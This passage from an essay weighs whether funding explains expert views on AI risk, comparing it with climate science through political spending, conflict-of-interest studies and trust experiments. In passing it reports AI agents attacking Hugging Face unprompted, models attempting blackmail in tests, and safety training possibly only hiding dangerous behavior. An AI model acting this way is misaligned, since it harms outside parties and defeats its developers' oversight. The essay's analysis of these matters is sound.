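Claims about how soon it might happen depend much more on people inside the companies. Amodei's belief that AI is now speeding up its own development rests largely on what he and other company leaders can see in their laboratories. Outsiders can check some of the evidence. For example, the attack on Hugging Face hit a separate company, and METR investigated it, although Karpf and Sacks both question METR's independence from Anthropic. But only the companies and the people they choose have access to the strongest unreleased models. Ignoring employees because they have the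 clearest motive to mislead would also exclude most of the people who have seen the newest systems.

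## Industry money on the side that doubts AI risk

People who reject or play down AI risk often depend on someone's money too. AI companies and their investors could lose a great deal if governments restricted the technology. They pay for election campaigns against regulation, and they employ or fund many of the researchers who publish about AI. If money is a good reason to discount warnings about AI, it could also be a good reason to discount reassurance.

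### Election spending against regulation

The largest political group opposing strict AI rules is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found filings showing that the group received $125 million from Greg Brockman of OpenAI, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. By early November 2026, Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million each to a group that appeals to Democratic voters and one that appeals to Republicans. Anthropic has given $40 million to the rival network, which favors regulation.

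Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections, $21.3 million of it for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a bill to regulate AI. Bores lost in June. After that the networks mostly stayed out of close races, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested seats in the general election. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge also reported that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

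Larger totals include money from both sides. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts political giving by AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million. That total includes Anthropic's money, so it doesn't measure only what the industry spends against regulation.

Investors in AI companies clearly gain from light regulation, so in that respect the charge is stronger here than it is against the philanthropists. But it fits the timing badly, because the panel of leading AI researchers that expressed skepticism about runaway machines met in 2009, and Leading the Future began in August 2025.

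The advertisements are also unlikely to change anyone's mind about AI, because they often don't mention it. Koltai describes two that Leading the Future's money paid for. One praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA," and the other called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior." Such advertisements can affect who sits in Congress, but they give voters no reason to think that AI is safe.

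The donors themselves may not think AI is safe. Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, reports that Brockman signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump that commits OpenAI to working with independent auditors. Yet Leading the Future, to which the Brockmans gave $25 million, opposes rules that "unduly constrain" AI development. Someone could hold both positions because they believe AI is dangerous but think most proposed laws would do more harm than good, or because they want only the rules that suit their company. Either way, a donation to Leading the Future shows which laws the donor prefers, but very little about how large the donor thinks the risk is.

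### Groups that don't name their donors

Leading the Future discloses its donors, but its sister nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, Leading the Future funds Build American AI, which almost certainly has other donors too. The AI newsletter Obsolete quotes journalist Taylor Lorenz's report that marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the group's message. The videos were to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. That message can support faster development without addressing whether AI might escape human control.

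Innovation Council Action, which also campaigns against regulation, said in March 2026 that it would spend $100 million on the elections. David Sacks endorsed it. Three months later, *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*, published by Transformer, found no election spending by the group and noted that one of its YouTube videos had 15 views. The group said earlier reports about its spending and structure were still accurate. In November, *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reported that the money had never appeared. A company filing in Utah listed three directors of the group, two of them senior executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm Sacks founded. Craft said it was not a donor and that its employees could serve on nonprofit boards in their personal capacity.

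The $100 million therefore does not belong in the total for industry spending. Nobody outside the group knows who its donors are or how many of them have investments in AI.

Some of the publicity is covert. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, traced tracking links in posts on X and concluded that more than 80 influencers had probably been paid to share articles about AI. The links led to at least two dozen campaigns that the marketing company Urban Legend appears to have run. Many of the articles attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended sales of Nvidia's chips to China, and only three urged caution about AI. Most of the posts did not say they were advertisements. One post that did say so named Build American AI, and several campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action. The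 tracking links do not identify the clients who paid for them, and Urban Legend declined to comment.

This is good evidence of a publicity effect. People who judge opinion about AI from social media will overestimate how many others came to dislike safety advocates on their own.

### The backlash of September 2026

Model Republic had already looked at the attacks that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Johnston (2026) asked in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* whether these came from honest skeptics or from a campaign connected to the industry. Johnston used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, identified dozens of accounts spreading the criticism and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult," linking AI safety to the political left, criticizing METR and arguing that existing liability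 law made new rules unnecessary. All nine had circulated for a long time but rose sharply just after Coxon resigned.

Johnston found that an overlapping group of accounts produced or amplified much of this material. They included Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House, the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and doesn't disclose its donors. Johnston admits that several other commentators had only uncertain links to the industry. Some of the heaviest posters had no known links, and a few critics on the left dismissed the warnings as industry hype. Johnston also accepts that well-funded groups work hard to publicize AI risk and says they deserve skepticism too.

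Johnston searched for accounts that were already pushing the criticism, so the analysis shows which accounts were vocal but not what share of all critics have ties to the industry. The sudden rise doesn't show coordination either, because Coxon's posts had 173 million views and sincere critics would also have answered them that week. Johnston runs the Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, and so has a side in the dispute, although readers can look up many of the posts.

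Johnston concludes that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign applies as much to the accusers as to their targets. That is a fair reply to Sacks, but it is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

### Company money in AI research

Industry money spent on elections and influencers mostly affects what the public hears. Industry funding weakens skeptical researchers' opinions as evidence only if it reaches the researchers, and a good deal of it does.

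*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the branch of AI that produced chatbots. It counted a paper as having a conflict of interest if at least one author listed a company affiliation. By this definition, 27.65% of the papers from the whole period had a conflict, as did more than a third of those from 2024. Only 2.68% of all the papers came entirely from company authors, so most of the other papers with a conflict were collaborations with universities.

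The count is less alarming than the term "conflict of interest" makes it sound. Any reader can see these affiliations on the papers, and Bosten and Kleinberg stress that having a conflict does not mean acting on it. Many of the papers are about subjects such as translation, where a company has no reason to want a particular view of catastrophe. The count also includes authors at OpenAI, some of whom are worried about AI. But it leaves out university researchers who take company grants without listing the company as an affiliation. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the field's main association does not require authors to declare conflicts, and they suggest adding a checkbox to the submission form.

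In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and their colleagues looked at grants instead of employers, searching the acknowledgments of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, large technology companies funded about 10% of the papers and public or nonprofit bodies funded about 51%. The remaining 39% named no funder. The 10% and 51% are minimum figures, because authors do not always acknowledge their funding.

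About 12% of papers with company funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company-funded papers also tended to cite one another, which could help spread a company's preferred ideas, as happened with the makers of heart-rhythm drugs. But the excess was only about 2%, and shared subject matter could explain it, since companies pay for research on the largest and newest models, and papers on the same subject cite each other whoever funds them. Gnewuch and Ruas did not examine whether the papers that cited each other agreed about anything.

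The ties may be closer in research on AI's effects on society. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers on the ethical and social implications of AI in leading journals had an author with financial ties to a large technology company. That is a reason to check this literature for bias, but the figure doesn't show which way the papers leaned.

Companies also control much of the data. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue that technology companies can withhold unfavorable internal studies, publish favorable ones and choose which academics to support, without committing fraud. They also say the field's lenient disclosure rules make this harder to notice.

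Their most specific example of a possible effect on conclusions comes from social media research. In a study of whether Facebook improved well-being, Meta's researchers accepted a result as significant if it had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance. Studies of whether the platform affected the 2020 US election used a stricter standard. One estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%. The probability of such a result arising by chance was 1.5%, but it rose to 7.6% after a correction for testing many outcomes. The researchers reported no significant effect, although 7.6% would have met the standard used in the well-being study.

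Correcting for many tests is normal practice, and the election studies were collaborations with outside academics, so the difference may be innocent. But it shows how a company could make benefits easier to find than harms without inventing data. A company that tests its own AI models for dangerous behavior makes similar choices.

### Five authors with company ties

The clearest case of undisclosed interests is a 2024 policy article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they commit to far-reaching rules. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that five of the article's seventeen authors had company affiliations that it did not mention. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies including World Labs, Together.ai and Databricks.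 Regulation could affect all of these companies.

In October 2024 the authors added a note to the article saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the views were their own. The note did not name those authors or the companies. People in the field probably knew about some of these ties, but a legislator might have taken the authors for university scientists with nothing at stake. The omission was a mistake for the same reason as Willie Soon's, although openly founding a company is different from calling a scientific paper a "deliverable."

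The ties don't settle whether the article was right. Casper and colleagues identified no such affiliation for the other twelve authors, who signed the same text. The article did not deny that AI is risky, and it called for testing and a system for reporting incidents. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as a single camp.

They are less careful when they invite readers to guess the sources of three quotations. One is from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, one was written by a physicist opposing action on climate change in 1990, and one was written by members of Congress about an AI bill in 2024. The three sound alike, and all ask for better evidence before the government acts. But people who sincerely think the evidence is thin ask for the same thing as people who are stalling, so the resemblance doesn't show that anyone is stalling. The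 doctor's request was unreasonable because there was already strong evidence that smoking kills.

The better argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* is about access to evidence, not funding. AI companies hold much of the evidence about AI's dangers and have little reason to publish it. If governments wait for proof before they require companies to disclose anything, the proof may never appear. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to start with rules that produce evidence.

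### The comparison nobody has made

The medical reviews compared trial results by funder, but none of these studies of company money in AI research compared researchers' conclusions about AI risk that way. Without such a comparison, nobody can say whether company money makes AI research more reassuring, or by how much.

A useful study would start with questions that several groups have tested, such as whether safety training removes a dangerous behavior from a model or only hides it. Reviewers who did not know who wrote or funded each paper would rate how reassuring its results and conclusions were. The researchers would then compare unfunded papers with those funded by AI companies, by governments and by safety donors such as Coefficient Giving, who could bias research in the opposite direction from the companies.

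A study of about 420 papers, half of them company-funded and half independent, could be enough. If half of the independent papers were reassuring, and company funding raised that share by the factor of 1.27 that Cochrane found for drugs, a study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. The harder part would be finding that many papers on questions similar enough to compare.

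A second part would follow people. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. The same could be done with survey answers about the chance of catastrophe, and with people who receive safety grants. A control group of similar researchers whose funding did not change would show how much opinion was shifting anyway. Together the two parts could separate the effects that critics tend to run together:

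| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Company-funded papers are more reassuring, and researchers become more reassuring after taking company money | Conclusion effect |
| Company-funded papers are more reassuring, but researchers' views don't change when they take the money | Selection effect |
| Funders pay for different questions, but papers on the same question agree | Topic effect |
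| Funders pay for similar questions, and the papers agree | Little or no effect of funding on research |

The researchers would have to say in advance which answer each company wanted. A drug's manufacturer wants the drug to work, but AI companies' interests conflict with one another. A chip maker probably prefers reassuring findings, whereas critics accuse Anthropic of profiting from alarm. If the researchers decided what each company wanted after seeing the results, they could describe any difference as bias toward the funder.

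### Skeptics whom the industry doesn't pay

Many people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe have no reason to please AI companies. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, regards talk of extinction as a distraction from present harms. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, she lost her job at Google in 2020 after refusing to retract a paper about problems with language models. Google said she had resigned. Someone who repeated whatever the industry wanted would probably not have ended up in that dispute. Open Philanthropy helped to fund the superforecasters' tournament, but its money doesn't easily explain their low estimate either.

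Some skeptics neither work for technology companies nor take their grants. Funding is no reason to discount their doubts, just as it is no reason to discount warnings from people with a financial interest in playing down AI risk. The arguments of skeptics with industry money can still have value, because a reader can examine them without trusting the people who make them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue in *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to check them against. This argument would be no stronger or weaker if Meta had paid for the book. One can object that governments often have to prepare for events without precedent, or that forecasters with good records on other questions may deserve some trust on this one. The argument also counts against confident reassurance, because the superforecasters'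 estimate of 0.38% can't be checked against past cases any more than the safety leaders' 25% can.

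## Why the same argument is judged differently in the two fields

Many people accept the funding charge in one field and reject it in the other. They may have good reasons, because the five tests give different results:

| Test | Agreement that humans are warming the climate | Agreement that AI could cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Did the belief come before the money? | The prediction of warming did; agreement on the cause did not | Mostly yes for AI researchers in general; unclear for safety specialists |
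| Do people with different or opposed paymasters agree? | Yes, including an oil company's own scientists | Partly; many academics worry, but less than safety leaders do |
| Does opinion move when the funder's wishes change? | Not so far, after nearly two years | No clear test yet |
| Does the funder gain from this conclusion? | Some regulators may; most politicians don't clearly gain | It depends on the funder and the warning |
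| Can outsiders check the evidence? | Mostly yes | They can check tests and incidents, but not the chance of catastrophe |

Climate scientists do better on most rows of the table, so someone who trusts them more than AI safety specialists isn't necessarily a hypocrite. But people also have worse reasons for treating the fields differently, and experiments have found several of them.

### Measurements and forecasts

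Anyone can download the temperature records and recalculate the trend. A critic who blames government grants for the result has to explain why Richard Muller, who had doubted it, got the same result.

Someone who puts the chance that humanity will lose control of its future at 25% has to judge how fast AI will improve, whether safety methods will keep up and how governments will respond. The forecaster's hopes, training or employer can influence each of these judgments, and nobody can check the figure by repeating a measurement. Drug company money seemed to matter most in research on statins for healthy people, where researchers also had to rely heavily on assumptions. The same suspicion of a funder should therefore count for more against a forecast about AI than against a temperature record.

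This contrast arises partly because people often compare the best-supported claim about the climate with the most speculative claim about AI. But climate research also includes judgments about the future, such as how much economic damage each ton of carbon will do, and AI research includes results that others can reproduce. A fairer comparison would match "the planet has warmed" with "AI models have attempted blackmail in tests," and "AI will probably end human control" with "climate change will probably destroy civilization," which few climate scientists say.

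People also need expert agreement about AI less than they did in 2016, when hardly anyone outside the field could check whether AI systems would do serious harm that their developers had not intended. By late 2026, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, and outside partners had seen how well Claude Mythos could break into computer systems. Readers who learn of an attack from its victim don't have to ask who funds AI safety institutes. They don't have to ask when independent researchers have repeated a laboratory test either, although companies still decide which of their own tests to publish.

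This evidence shows only that AI systems can act against their developers' wishes and do damage. Whether such failures could grow into a permanent loss of human control is still a matter of judgment, so on that question it matters how much experts agree and who pays them.

### Many funders or a few

Dozens of governments pay for climate research, including some that depend on oil exports, and Exxon paid for its own. AI safety has relied on fewer funders. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that over a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. That spending created a pipeline of people into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Two of the main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, also invested in the same AI company.

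The difference matters because, as in the example of ten experts, a suspicion that applies to everyone at once weakens the evidence from their agreement much more than a separate suspicion about each person. AI safety specialists are closer than climate scientists to having a single common cause for their agreement, but this is no reason to discount AI researchers outside that field.

### When the industry gives the warning

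ExxonMobil's leaders cast doubt on climate science, while the heads of several AI companies have said that their own technology might destroy humanity. Some people conclude that the danger from AI must be real, because no company would frighten its customers without a reason. Others think the warnings must be hype, because companies say what helps them sell their products.

Both groups need to estimate how often a company would give such a warning if there were no danger. Suppose it would give one 80% of the time if the danger were real. If warnings hurt its business, it might give one only 10% of the time when there was no danger, which makes the likelihood ratio 8. If warnings help it sell products or burden rivals, it might give one 60% of the time even if there were no danger, and the ratio falls to about 1.3. For a reader who finds the two accounts equally plausible, the ratio is about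 2.3.

Even on the cynical account, the ratio is slightly above 1, so a warning that is also a sales pitch is still weak evidence of danger, not evidence of safety.

The same reasoning applies to the oil companies' denials. A company that makes its money from oil would probably have played down global warming whether or not it was happening, so people could learn very little from its public statements. They could learn much more from what its scientists told their managers, and the same goes for what people say privately inside AI companies.

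Whether the AI industry resembles the oil industry also depends on which AI companies a writer chooses. The heads of Nvidia and of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have been reassuring about AI, so in public they resemble ExxonMobil's leaders more than Anthropic's leaders do.

Public distrust of AI companies doesn't show how people interpret warnings about AI. In a Bentley University and Gallup poll that Semafor reported in July 2026, only 27% of US adults trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Someone who distrusts a company's behavior may believe its warning as a confession or dismiss it as advertising. *Conditional Values* (2026) argues that researchers should measure trust in technology companies, government regulators and scientific experts separately because they are not interchangeable.

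Researchers have begun running experiments that vary the source of information about AI risk. In *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, Zhang (2026) tested 635 Chinese adults in April 2026, attributing the information to AI companies, scientists, governments or one of three other sources. Participants rated the information's credibility, and rated their trust in AI before and after receiving it. Data like these let researchers compare reactions to a company's warning with reactions to a scientist's, but don't show which source deserves more trust.

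### Judging experts by their answers

People often judge whether someone is an expert by whether they agree with them. *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, 2011) showed this in an experiment with about 1,500 US adults. Participants saw a fictional scientist's photograph and credentials, which included a university professorship and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Some then read a passage in which the scientist warned that humans were dangerously warming the planet, while others read one in which the same scientist said it was too early to conclude that.

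When the scientist gave the warning, 88% of participants with egalitarian and communal values called the scientist trustworthy and knowledgeable, compared with 23% of those who valued hierarchy and individualism. The second group gave the higher ratings when the scientist played down the danger. Kahan and colleagues found similar patterns for experts on nuclear waste and handgun laws.

This behavior is sometimes rational. Most people would think less of an astronomer who said the moon was hollow, whatever the astronomer's credentials. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) describes a model in which a report depends on both whether the claim is true and whether the source is reliable. The model can be used to work out how much an implausible claim should lower trust in its source.

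Suppose a doubter and a believer both think a scientist is 60% likely to be reliable. A reliable scientist always gives the right answer, while an unreliable one asserts the claim half the time regardless of the truth. The scientist then asserts the claim:

| | Chance the claim is true, before | Chance the claim is true, after | Chance the scientist is reliable, before | Chance the scientist is reliable, after |
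|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubter | 20% | 50% | 60% | 38% |
| Believer | 80% | 94% | 60% | 71% |

Someone who believes a claim and someone who doubts it can reasonably end up with very different opinions of a scientist who supports it. But the doubter, who now trusts the scientist less, should also be much more willing to believe the claim than before. It is a mistake to trust the scientist less without also becoming more willing to believe the claim. Anyone who does this each time an expert disagrees can dismiss any number of experts. Looking up an expert's funding only after hearing an unwelcome answer makes the mistake easier, because nearly every expert has a funder who can be blamed for the answer.

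People do sometimes learn, however. *Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) found that telling people about the scientific consensus affected their views of both climate change and climate scientists. If Kahan's explanation were complete, such messages should have driven opposing groups further apart, but most later experiments have not found this.

Politics also seems to affect opinions of climate scientists much more than it affects opinions of AI scientists. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked US adults how credible, careful and unbiased scientists seemed, and whether science corrected its mistakes and brought benefits. On a five-point scale, liberals rated climate science 1.32 points higher than conservatives did in 2023, while the gap for AI science in 2025 was 0.28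 points. Political ideology accounted for about 31% of the variation in views of climate science and 2% in views of AI science.

Americans judged AI scientists more harshly overall than climate scientists. They rated AI scientists 2.97 out of 5 for trustworthiness on average, compared with 3.62 for climate scientists, and thought them more biased. But the survey asked about AI scientists in general, and many respondents were probably thinking of the people who build AI rather than those who warn about it. Walter and colleagues concluded that AI "has (at least yet) not been politicized in the United States," but they collected their last answers in February 2025, well before the White House began to attack effective altruism.

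### When a motive is a good reason for doubt

Introductory logic books usually call it a fallacy to answer a claim by pointing to the speaker's self-interest. *Why There Is No Argumentum Ad Hominem Fallacy* (2006) disputes this. The relevance of self-interest depends largely on whether the listener has to rely on the speaker's word. If a drug company's spokesperson says "trust me, it's safe," the company's interest is relevant because the listener has nothing else to go on. If the spokesperson provides the trial data and the listener can analyze it, the spokesperson's motives matter much less.

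Most people are in between, because they can follow some of the evidence but have to take the rest on trust. In the model Hahn and colleagues use, their doubt about the source limits how far even excellent evidence can move a belief. A source that is 60% likely to be reliable and, if unreliable, asserts the claim half the time whether or not it is true can raise a belief from 50% to at most 80%. If the source is 90% likely to be reliable, the limit is 95%.

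Ordinary people seem to reason roughly like this. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 British high school students short dialogues, including one about whether a new drug was safe. The speaker cited either one experiment or fifty that had found no side effects, and the source was either the journal *Science* or a mass email. The students found fifty experiments more convincing than one, and the difference was larger when the source was *Science*.

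Doctors have been tested on funding more directly. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues sent 269 American internists summaries of made-up trials of three made-up drugs. Each doctor read three summaries, which varied in how rigorous the trial was and in whether it named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no funder. The doctors rated their confidence in the conclusions and their willingness to prescribe each drug on a scale of 1 to 7, according to Scientific American's *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results?*

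The doctors preferred drugs tested in rigorous trials, but at every level of rigor they rated company-funded trials lower. Their odds of being more willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the NIH had.

An editorial in the same issue of the journal, "Believe the Data," criticized this discount, according to NEJM Clinician. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) defended it. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* explains how the doctors could have been rational. A summary can describe a trial's methods accurately without revealing that the company withheld data, left other trials unpublished or hired a ghostwriter. If these problems are more common in company research, a doctor should trust it less even when the methods look identical, though it is hard to say how much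 less. The Incidental Economist also noted the irony that three of the study's nine authors had received money from drug companies or their trade association.

Other doctors did not react this way. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that disclosing funding or conflicts had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomized study of Dutch psychiatrists, found that disclosing company funding did not change how reliable they thought a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic was. Psychiatrists who received company money or visits from sales representatives found the trial more credible than their colleagues did. This may be because people are more forgiving of funders they know, but the difference could have other causes.

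The doctors who gave less weight to company-funded drug trials could justify it with studies comparing those trials with independent ones. A critic who equally discounts work funded by climate grants or AI safety donations is relying on a measurement made in medicine.

People without medical training may give financial ties too much weight. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, tested 439 college students and then 199 other US adults. Participants read unfamiliar scientific claims, such as that a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of cancer. Some claims came with a criticism of the research or the researcher, and participants rated their attitude to each claim on a six-point scale:

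| Criticism | Fall in support, students | Fall in support, other adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The researcher had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The researcher had faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Other researchers thought the researcher was sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Learning that a researcher had taken money did about as much damage as learning that the study was badly flawed. The differences between the first three rows were not statistically significant. Yet a missing control group is a flaw in the study, while a consulting fee is only a reason to look for flaws. Even more oddly, an accusation of sloppiness had no clear effect on participants' attitudes, although the researcher's colleagues were saying that the work was unreliable.

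The participants had only one researcher's word for each claim, so a conflict of interest gave them good reason to doubt it. They would have had less reason if several teams with different funders had found the same thing. The experiment helps explain why the funding charge is persuasive, but it doesn't show whether the charge is correct for a whole field. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91% of anti-vaccine websites say conflicts of interest are rife in medicine.

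### What consistency would require

Some critics reject the charge that grants explain climate scientists' agreement but accept that philanthropists bought concern about AI. Timnit Gebru wrote in *Wired* in 2022 that wealthy effective altruists were steering AI research toward their own priorities. The paper over which she lost her job at Google relies on mainstream climate science when it criticizes the energy use of language models. These positions are consistent because her complaint is mainly that funding affects which topics researchers study, which it clearly does.

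Critics who say that donations explain why AI experts are worried need to say why grants don't explain climate scientists' agreement. They could answer that Exxon's scientists and many unconnected governments accepted the climate findings, while much of the support for a 25% chance of catastrophe comes from people whom the same few donors support. But they would then have to accept that this answer weakens the safety leaders' estimates more than those of other AI researchers, and that it gives equal reason to question reassurance from people with AI company money. If they defend climate scientists by saying that those scientists could earn more in the oil industry, they also have to consider the safety researchers who could earn more at AI companies.

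Other people distrust climate scientists but take warnings about AI seriously. The American broadcaster Glenn Beck presented a 2007 television special that attacked alarm about climate change. In October 2025 he signed a call organized by the Future of Life Institute to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. One donor had supplied most of that institute's money. Someone can hold both views for reasons unrelated to funding, but anyone who dismisses climate scientists because of their grants should find the same charge stronger against AI safety specialists, who have fewer and more closely connected funders.

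To be consistent, this person could drop the charge against climate scientists, or accept that agreement among safety specialists is weak evidence and rely on incidents and arguments instead. Or he could defend the difference by saying that governments gain power from alarm about the climate while donors gain nothing from alarm about AI. But alarm about AI could give governments more power too, and in 2025 the US government tried to use its power to play down climate change.

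Some writers treat warnings about climate and AI as parts of the same problem. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen complained of a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and listed "existential risk" and "sustainability" among its names. He has also accused some supporters of AI regulation of seeking profit. But his own firm profits if investors and governments stay calm about AI, so if financial interest is a reason to doubt people who warn, it is also a reason to doubt him.

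Writers on the other side compare AI skeptics to climate skeptics, as Casper and colleagues did with their unlabeled quotations. If they want readers to suspect that an industry is behind calls for more evidence, they should also expect questions about the donors who fund calls for action.

Some people distrust research regardless of who funds it. Dave Verardo, who managed climate research grants at the National Science Foundation and taught university students about science policy, told Curry in 2015 that he had asked successive classes, about 80 students in all, whether they trusted research with private, industry or government funding. All of them found every source suspect. Their view is consistent, but they may not have noticed that it gives them a reason to believe some findings. If an oil company and an environmental agency would prefer different answers, a student who distrusts both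 has good reason to believe them when they agree.

Curry concluded instead that industry funding of research that challenges the mainstream "could actually be healthy" for climate science. The argument is reasonable, since researchers with different funders are more likely to notice each other's mistakes. By the same reasoning, the first large donations to AI safety were healthy too, because they paid for research on a danger that other funders mostly ignored. But the benefit comes from variety, so it shrinks as a new donor comes to dominate the field. Someone who accepts the argument should now want people who own no shares in AI companies to give more money to researchers who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe.
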